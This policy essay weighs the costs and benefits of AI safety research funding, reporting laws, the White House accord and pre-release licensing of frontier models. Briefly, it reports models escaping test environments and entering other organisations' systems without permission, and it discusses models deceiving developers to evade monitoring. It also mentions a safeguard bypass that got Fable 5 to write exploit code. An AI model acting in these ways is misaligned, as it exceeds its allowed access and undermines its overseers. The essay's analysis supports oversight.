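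Shulman and Thornley's package of countermeasures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect it to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year cuts the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. They find it more reasonable to assume a reduction of half a percentage point, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, which makes the benefit more than twenty times the cost.

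The valuation is cautious, but the reduction of 0.1 percentage points has little support. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the reduction means but gives little reason to believe the package would achieve it.

The package could also pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI portion were useless, so passing would be little evidence for funding AI research in particular. The items Shulman and Thornley price individually add up to about $320 billion. About $300 billion of that is for biodefence, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

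We can apply the same cautious assumptions to the AI portion alone. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion must reduce it by about 0.0015 points to be justified. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove about 0.15% of the risk for a decade.

### Current spending and its required probability

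Published figures cover only parts of AI safety spending, which is spread across company computers, salaries, grants and donations. Fortune (2025) put total federal spending on AI research and development at well under $4 billion a year, most of it unrelated to catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* looked at the AI grants of the National Science Foundation, a large federal funder of basic research. About 6% of the money went to robustness, meaning work on systems that keep functioning in unfamiliar conditions, and about 2% to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If all federal AI research had the same proportions, the two fields together would get less than $320 million a year. Shulman and Thornley mention one $20 million programme at the foundation dedicated to safety.

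Companies probably spend more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), collects figures that Anthropic has disclosed. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At least 73% of its computing expense in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers, and in one week of 2026 about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If that week was typical and the whole 73% was research, Anthropic was spending about $240 million a quarter on computing for safety, or roughly $1 billion a year. This estimate excludes salaries, and the true computing figure may well be lower because the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use.

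RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) considers a $10 billion national programme. According to a description on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study uses break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The table illustrates the method, using the reference loss of $3.4 quadrillion and assuming no backfire risk. The federal row is an upper limit because it counts all federal AI research for a decade as safety research.

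| Spending | Cost | p* if e = 0.1% | p* if e = 1% | p* if e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of Anthropic's safety computing | $1 billion | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| National programme | $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Ten years of all federal AI research | $40 billion | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.012% |

The more likely a person thinks catastrophe is, the less effective the national programme has to be to justify its cost. Someone who accepts the median superforecaster's estimate of about 0.05% per decade should support the programme if it removes at least 0.6% of the risk. For someone who accepts the median AI expert's estimate of 0.4%, it needs to remove only 0.07%.

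These percentages refer to the danger that remains after companies have done their own safety research. If Anthropic and its competitors would solve a problem anyway because customers demand a solution, a public grant for the same problem adds nothing. A grant adds most where a company has little reason to fund the research itself, such as when all its competitors could copy the resulting method.

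### How much money the field could absorb

Spread over ten years, the national programme would cost $1 billion a year. That is fifty times the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme and more than a quarter of all federal spending on AI research. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, it would pay for 2,000 people. Few experienced safety researchers are likely to be available, so much of the early money would go to training newcomers or hiring people away from other useful jobs.

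The later money could therefore achieve much less than the first. Suppose the best $2 billion of projects remove 0.8% of the danger and the remaining $8 billion remove another 0.2%. The required probability is then 0.03% for the whole programme, about 0.007% for the first $2 billion and about 0.12% for the other $8 billion. The median superforecaster's estimate would justify the programme as a whole, but not the last $8 billion considered separately, so that forecaster should prefer to stop at $2 billion.

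Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the federal government can close the gap between AI's risks and the work on making it safe, but that philanthropy is too small to do so. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose spending raised the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This precedent suggests that public funding for AI safety might not crowd out private money either, but medical research already had universities and laboratories that could use the funding. Patents also measure the amount of research done, not the reduction in danger that a safety programme has to achieve.

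The programme might still be worth its cost even if companies cut their safety budgets in response. If they withdrew fifty cents for each public dollar, society would get half as much extra research but also use half as many extra resources. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify the programme would therefore stay the same, unless companies used the savings to develop more powerful models faster.

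### Research or slower development

Money can be spent faster on computing power than on hiring, but computing power has other uses. Anthropic says that demand for its computing has historically exceeded its supply. A chip running a safety experiment can't be used at the same time to serve customers or train a stronger model, so when chips are scarce, safety research does mean giving up some other benefits.

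Gan models this choice for a single company over 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms the top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator that wants more safety research can take computing power for it from either of the other two uses. Taking it from customers worsens their service now but doesn't delay development, while taking it from capability research delays development by about three days for each percentage point moved.

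Slowing development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. Under Gan's central assumptions, computing taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers. But slowing development also makes everyone wait longer for the finished AI and for the computing that becomes free once development ends. The better choice depends on how much of that computing customers can use. If they end up with more than 63.5% of the total, the regulator should keep development at full speed and take the computing for safety research from customers. If they end up with less, it should slow development instead.

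Each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last, so a regulator who wants a lot of safety research should eventually slow development too. The regulator should also slow development if capability research already takes up more than about 64% of computing, because slowing it then causes less delay. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 figures that extra safety computing there should come from capability research. This conclusion is tentative because the 73% includes free users as well as research. It also depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

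In the model, safety research greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe. Suppose customers give up service worth about two months of the 18-month total, and the company does most of the extra safety work early, when computing is scarcer but most of the danger still lies ahead. The probability then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version of the model. Cutting capability research as well would lower the 51% by less than one percentage point.

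The same research removes 32% of the danger in the case where catastrophe is more likely and 45% in the other, although it reduces the risk in any given month by about the same proportion in both. When catastrophe is very likely, preventing it once often only postpones it. Efficacy (e) is therefore lower for people with a very high p(doom), and using a single e for everyone overstates how much research would reduce the danger they foresee.

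If the lost service were worth $1 trillion a year, giving up two months of it would cost about $175 billion, and the required probability would be around 0.01%. That is lower than the probability required for the $10 billion programme at an efficacy of 1%, because the researchers in Gan's model remove nearly half of a small risk. Gan fitted their productivity to a judgement, not to observations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that strict safety requirements would lower a 75% risk to 40%, and Gan treated those requirements as equivalent to a twelve-month pause.

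### Safety research that makes AI more powerful

A technique that makes a model reliably follow instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Interpretability research might help engineers build a stronger model. If safety research brings dangerous AI closer, it leaves less time for other work on controlling that AI.

This kind of backfire risk differs from a fixed number of percentage points. Faster progress adds to the danger only if advanced AI is dangerous in the first place, so someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely should also think that the speed-up does little harm. It is more natural to treat the added danger as a fraction g of the existing probability. The backfire risk is then g × p, and the required probability becomes

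p* = (C/L) / (e − g)

For the $10 billion programme with an efficacy of 1%, a g of 0.5% doubles the required probability from about 0.03% to 0.06%, and a g of 0.9% raises it tenfold, to about 0.3%. If g reaches 1%, the programme speeds up the danger as much as it reduces it, and no probability of catastrophe can justify the cost.

Knowing about such side effects could help a regulator a lot. Gan tested a regulator who has to set the shares of computing before learning how safety research works. In the cases where safety work did not advance capability, the chosen rule came within 0.3 percentage points of the best one. In the main case where it did, the regulator's worst result was 5.9 points higher than necessary. Learning beforehand whether safety work advances capability would have eliminated that loss, but learning whether the research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

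In Gan's model, though, the regulator errs by doing too little safety research. If safety work also advances capability, it delays development less than expected, so the regulator could have done more of it. The model sets a deadline because a rival might overtake a slow company, so some extra speed is welcome. The same speed-up is a drawback for a government that worries mainly about AI arriving too soon. Such a government should favour projects with a large gap between e and g, such as tests that detect whether a model is deceiving its operators, over general improvements in how well models follow instructions.

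## Reporting rules for large training runs and safety incidents

A reporting rule costs a small fraction of what the $10 billion research programme would. It requires companies to tell a public office, or the public, what they are building, how they have tested it and what has gone wrong. Companies remain free to build and sell what they like, so the direct cost is mostly staff time. But a report reduces the danger only if someone reads it and decides differently because of it.

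Some reporting rules apply when a company trains a very large model, and others apply when there is a safety incident, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it.

### How regulators count computing

A rule about large models needs a measure of size that a company can work out before training starts. American rules use the number of arithmetic operations in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion. (The EU's threshold is a tenth of that.)

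Most of these operations come in pairs. The computer multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, A × B + C, which counts as two operations. Engineers estimate the total at about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two of the six process the token and four adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Counting each pair as one operation would halve the figure.

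### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have covered anyone in the United States who was using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or planned to within six months. It would also have covered owners of computing clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days, so the government would have known who could train a covered model as well as who was training or planning to train one.

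Companies would have emailed the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions about their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the finished model and how it had performed in safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing anything covered by the rule would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The bureau estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes the burden as one email every few months from about five companies. That leaves out answering the bureau's questions, which would have been most of the work. But if five companies had shared the 5,000 hours, each would have spent about half of one employee's time, which is very little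 for a company that trains such models.

The government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind it. According to Winter and Bullock, the AI companies had not objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which concerns industrial supplies for national defence.

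### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. The table compares California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) with the final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training | Same |
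| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

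Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. About every three months, these companies must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, about one seven-millionth of the reference loss.

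According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million on the law in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. This estimate includes reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services. There is no official figure for companies' costs. The bill's supporters argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. If they are right, the law adds little cost but also little information, except when a company would otherwise have stopped publishing.

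Under the RAISE Act, New York charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. This resembles a licence, but the Act lists no grounds on which the office could reject a statement. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By mid-November, registration was open and the state's attorney general had announced an enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

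### The White House accord

A promise by the companies is even less burdensome. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

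The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The accord's main weakness as a reporting system is that the findings go to a company's own directors, who may lose money by acting on them.

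The accord covers some events that the state laws probably miss. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody and involved no such deception would probably not be reportable, even though a government would want that kind of early warning.

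### What a report is worth

Economists call the benefit of being able to make a better decision the value of information. If a regulator would do the same thing whatever a report contained, the report is worth nothing to that regulator. For a reporting rule, efficacy is the product of three numbers:

e = chance that a report reveals the danger × chance that someone acts on it × share of the danger that the action removes

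The first number is the chance of a warning when a catastrophe would otherwise happen, because a warning about a harmless model saves nobody. Suppose that chance is 20%, the chance that someone acts is 25%, and the action removes 20% of the danger. Then e is 1%. Even with good reports, e is zero if nobody ever acts.

The 5,000 hours in the Commerce Department's proposal would cost $1 million a year at an assumed $200 an hour. Adding $2 million a year for government staff, as in California's estimate, brings the total to $30 million over ten years. Dividing that by the reference loss of $3.4 quadrillion gives about nine in a billion. With an efficacy of 1%, the required probability p* is therefore about 0.00009%, or one in 1.1 million. The median superforecaster's estimate, about 0.05% per decade, is more than 500 times higher. A person who accepts that estimate should support the rule even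 if it removes only 0.002% of the danger.

This leaves out the cost of acting on a report. If there is a 1% chance over the decade that a false alarm delays a harmless product, at a cost of $10 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, more than three times the cost of the paperwork. Reports can also leak. If leaked secrets added one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, the probability needed to justify the reporting rules would rise more than a hundredfold.

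The table shows these cases for two levels of efficacy. An efficacy of 0.01% could mean a 2% chance that a report reveals the danger, a 5% chance that someone acts on it, and an action that removes 10% of the danger. The state law case is an illustration that assumes ten companies and the state each spend $2 million a year.

| Rule | C over ten years | b | p* if e = 1% | p* if e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
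| Federal reporting rule | $30 million | 0 | 0.00009% | 0.009% |
| Federal rule with false alarms | $130 million | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| State law | $220 million | 0 | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| Federal rule with leaks | $30 million | one in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

Reports can also save money by showing that a restriction is unnecessary. If reassuring reports had a 1% chance of preventing restrictions that would have cost $1 trillion more than they were worth, that chance alone would be worth $10 billion. The reporting rule would then pay for itself even if the probability of catastrophe were zero.

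### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare for it. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what dangers or benefits it would bring. If it does arrive, some government oversight will be unavoidable, and it takes years to hire experts and learn to handle companies' secrets safely. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious is likely to act too late or clumsily.

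They also distrust rules written in advance. For example, Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. They want companies to publish what is safe to publish and send more sensitive details to a federal agency. They would then add independent audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and better pay for government experts.

In the formula for efficacy, this kind of capacity mainly raises the chance that someone acts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that evaluates AI models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose giving it at least $84 million a year, or $840 million over a decade. If this funding raised the chance of action from 5% to 25% and the other two numbers in the first example stayed the same, efficacy would rise from 0.2% to 1%.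 The incremental required probability would be about 0.003%, which is far higher than for the reporting rule alone but well below the median superforecaster's estimate.

Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on such preparation. They argue that even a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be justified a thousand times over. This doesn't follow for large sums. If a $10 billion programme has a 5% chance of removing 1% of the danger, its average efficacy is 0.05%, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is about 0.6%. That is higher than the median AI expert's estimate of 0.4% per decade. Counting future generations, or the benefits of AI going well, would strengthen the case, but there would still be a limit to how much spending was justified.

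### Disclosing how far AI does the research

A dangerous model might do harm before its developer releases it. AI systems already do part of the research at AI companies, and if they do more of it, progress could speed up with little warning to outsiders. The state laws require companies to summarize risk assessments for models they use internally, but not to reveal how much of their research is automated.

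Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose this voluntarily, along with how well AI performs particular research tasks and what has gone wrong. They would legally require public disclosure only of information about managing risks, including the documents that set out how a model should behave. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require companies to give some of this information to the government. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

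If a company reports that AI now does most of its research, a government could still ask for stronger security or more safety work before the next model exists. But the company may be unsure how much AI contributes, and no single figure fully measures it. For example, the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who chooses the experiments.

### Ageing thresholds and unread reports

When the Commerce Department proposed its rule, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was higher than the number used to train virtually every model in use. But training methods improve, and if they became twice as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need only an eighth as many in 2027. A company could then build it without having to report it. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered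 only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

They propose letting an agency set and revise the threshold. The Commerce Department planned to do this, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. An outdated threshold does less harm if new dangers appear first in the largest models, because the leading companies will still be above it. It matters more for dangers that spread later, such as a cheap model that helps people build weapons.

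A report is useless if the office receiving it has no staff to read it. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's Department of Justice said it would need extra money to carry out its part of SB 53. Neither state's law lets officials stop a dangerous model, so officials who received a warning would have to pass it on or use some other law.

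New York's charge on developers partly addresses this by giving the office money to hire readers. Publication also helps, since researchers, journalists and competitors can read the documents and put pressure on a company. A company may also become more careful because it must follow the framework it has published. But the small penalties limit that incentive. For the smallest company that counts as large, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

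### Secrets

A detailed report on a model's defences would help someone who wanted to steal the model. Both state laws let companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and exempt confidential reports from public-records requests. The Commerce Department promised similar confidentiality. Redactions make the published documents less useful, because outsiders can't tell whether they hide a secret or an embarrassing test result.

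Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the means to keep detailed reports secure, and would leave such reports to the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Fist and colleagues reply that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know much of the general science, though they accept that some recent breakthroughs should stay private. Because even a small backfire risk quickly outweighs the cost of paperwork, a rule should require only details that could change a decision.

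### Small duties that grow

People who accept a light reporting rule may still fear that stricter rules will follow. California passed SB 53 in 2025 as a narrower alternative to the vetoed SB 1047. A year later, in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents, the governor ordered state agencies to write safety regulations and revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November 2026 the governor announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, and Spangler reports that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

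This objection can matter far more than the cost of reporting. Suppose a reporting rule creates a 5% chance of later restrictions that cost $1 trillion more than they are worth. The expected cost is $50 billion, and at an efficacy of 1% the required probability rises to about 0.15%, three times the median superforecaster's estimate. But later restrictions count against the rule only if they are unjustified. The rule has worked if reports reveal a real danger and the government responds to it.

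California's experience is weak evidence that reporting causes the growth in duties, since its legislature passed the tougher SB 1047 before SB 53 existed. Duties can also shrink. The federal proposal disappeared, and New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators with more power may see problems everywhere, and they rely on elected officials to restrain those regulators. They also argue that an uninformed government is more likely to overreact in a crisis. If they are right, reporting could make excessive restrictions less likely, and the 5% in the example would become a saving. There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger, and for a rule this cheap, that question matters more than the hours companies spend on forms.

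## Government approval before a frontier model is released

Under licensing, a company cannot release a frontier model until a government agency approves it. A reporting law leaves that decision to the company, even if officials learn that the model is dangerous.

Registration and mandatory testing without a veto can look like licensing, but both are milder. Under registration, a company must file some details about itself before it operates, as New York will require from January 2027, but officials have no grounds to turn it away. Under mandatory testing, officials examine each model and can recommend changes, which the company can ignore. A power to withdraw models after release is closer to licensing than either, because a company that fears a recall will ask for permission first. The United States arrived at something like this in the summer of 2026.

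### From a voluntary programme to a veto

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The government responded with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to select those partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

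The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release usually follows the partners' trial, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies and leaves developers little way to contest a designation.

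On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

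The withdrawal was triggered by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the withdrawal removed almost no danger, because an attacker could have used one of the others. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them and the report could repeat the test.

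The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

By then OpenAI was in a similar position, because two White House offices had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step that shouldn't become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend against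 cyberattacks. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion as Conner on the day GPT-5.6 came out. Companies can't easily predict when the government will use its new power, partly because the legal basis is doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog post calls the export regulations a strained fit and notes that the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list.

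The administration finished the details of the voluntary programme in August but has not published them. Conner (2026) asks in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*) which models the programme covers, who may read its rules, and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), but the government has declined to produce the key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without these documents, outsiders don't know what the tests measure or what happens to a model that fails, so they can't estimate the programme's efficacy.

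### Amodei's aviation model and OpenAI's blueprint

Anthropic objected only to how the government had used its power, not to the government having it. In June, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that Congress regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

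Amodei had favoured only transparency laws until then. The essay explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst ones while adding pointless paperwork. Amodei thinks Mythos has now shown what form the danger takes for hacking, and he expects biological risks to follow soon.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes requiring companies to submit the most capable models to CAISI, the federal testing office, for evaluation before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty.

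| Arrangement | Must companies take part? | Who tests the model? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's registration | Yes | Nobody | No |
| Executive order of 2 June, as written | No | Federal agencies | No |
| US practice since 12 June | In effect | Federal agencies | Yes, if export controls apply |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, once CAISI is ready | CAISI | No |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | An agency or authorised private testers | Yes, for four kinds of danger |

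A veto adds safety only when a company would otherwise release a model despite bad results. How often that would happen is unclear. Publication of the results, lawsuits and customers' reactions already discourage such releases, but a company that is falling behind its competitors might release one anyway.

### What a 30-day wait costs

The tests cost far less than the delay they cause. If the newest models bring $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what people already get from older ones, a 30-day delay costs about $25 billion a year, or $250 billion over ten years. This doesn't depend much on how often companies release models. If they release three generations a year instead of one, each adds a third as much value and loses a third as much to the delay.

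To estimate efficacy (e), suppose half of the danger comes from models after their release, the tests catch 40% of the dangerous models, and stopping or repairing those prevents the catastrophe a quarter of the time. Multiplying the three gives an e of 5%. The estimate counts only the danger after release because a release rule does not address a model that escapes or does damage while only its developer is using it.

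With the reference loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the required probability is then about 0.15%, which is three times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.05% per decade and well under the median AI expert's 0.4%. The next table repeats this illustrative calculation for the three delays that officials and companies argued about in the spring, with efficacy held at 5% and no backfire risk.

| Delay | Cost over ten years | p* |
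|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $115 billion | about 0.07% |
| 30 days | $250 billion | about 0.15% |
| 90 days | $740 billion | about 0.44% |

A person who accepts the AI experts' median estimate should therefore support a 30-day review but reject a 90-day one, unless the extra two months would find much more. The superforecasters' median estimate is slightly too low to justify even a 14-day review.

The true cost could be lower. If officials test a model while the company is still running its own tests, the review may add no delay. In a staged release, some customers get the model early, as the 20 companies did with GPT-5.6, while the others still have the previous version. The delays in 2026 were also shorter than 30 days, at about 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6.

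But a recall disrupts people who have already built their work around a model, and the company can't plan for it. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch, and still had to withdraw the model three days after release. The company says that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases, since no developer knows how to make a model completely resistant to such tricks. The changes officials demand in return for approval can also cause losses that continue after the delay is over. For example, each harmless request that Fable 5's new filter blocks is a small loss.

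### The 1962 drug amendments

Drug approval is the best-studied example of a government making people wait for new technology. In his essay, Amodei lists drugs with cars and aircraft as products that need safety rules, but he also complains that a typical drug takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he predicts that AI will produce more new drugs than the agencies can handle.

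Before 1962, American drug review favoured release. From 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Similarly, the main difference between OpenAI's blueprint and a licence is that the blueprint allows release by default.

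In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and used sales to judge what the missing ones would have been worth to patients. He then subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on everything Americans spent on medicines.

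Later research suggests that the law caused only part of the fall. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the American law. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The comparison implies that the stricter American rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug, and that other causes, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, account for the rest of the fall. It isn't a perfect comparison, because Britain introduced some safety checks of its own in those years.

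Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. His calculation relies on doctors and patients soon learning which drugs work, so that useless ones stop selling. But when the 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, many turned out to be ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. These figures count products rather than sales, so they don't show how much money patients had wasted on ineffective drugs.

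A 5–10% tax on $300 billion a year would be $15–30 billion, about the same as the cost of the 30-day delay. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Peltzman's figure mostly measures the loss from drugs that were never released, while the delay calculation assumes that every model is still released, but a month late. If licensing also discouraged models worth another $25 billion a year, the ten-year cost would be $500 billion and the required probability would rise to about 0.3%.

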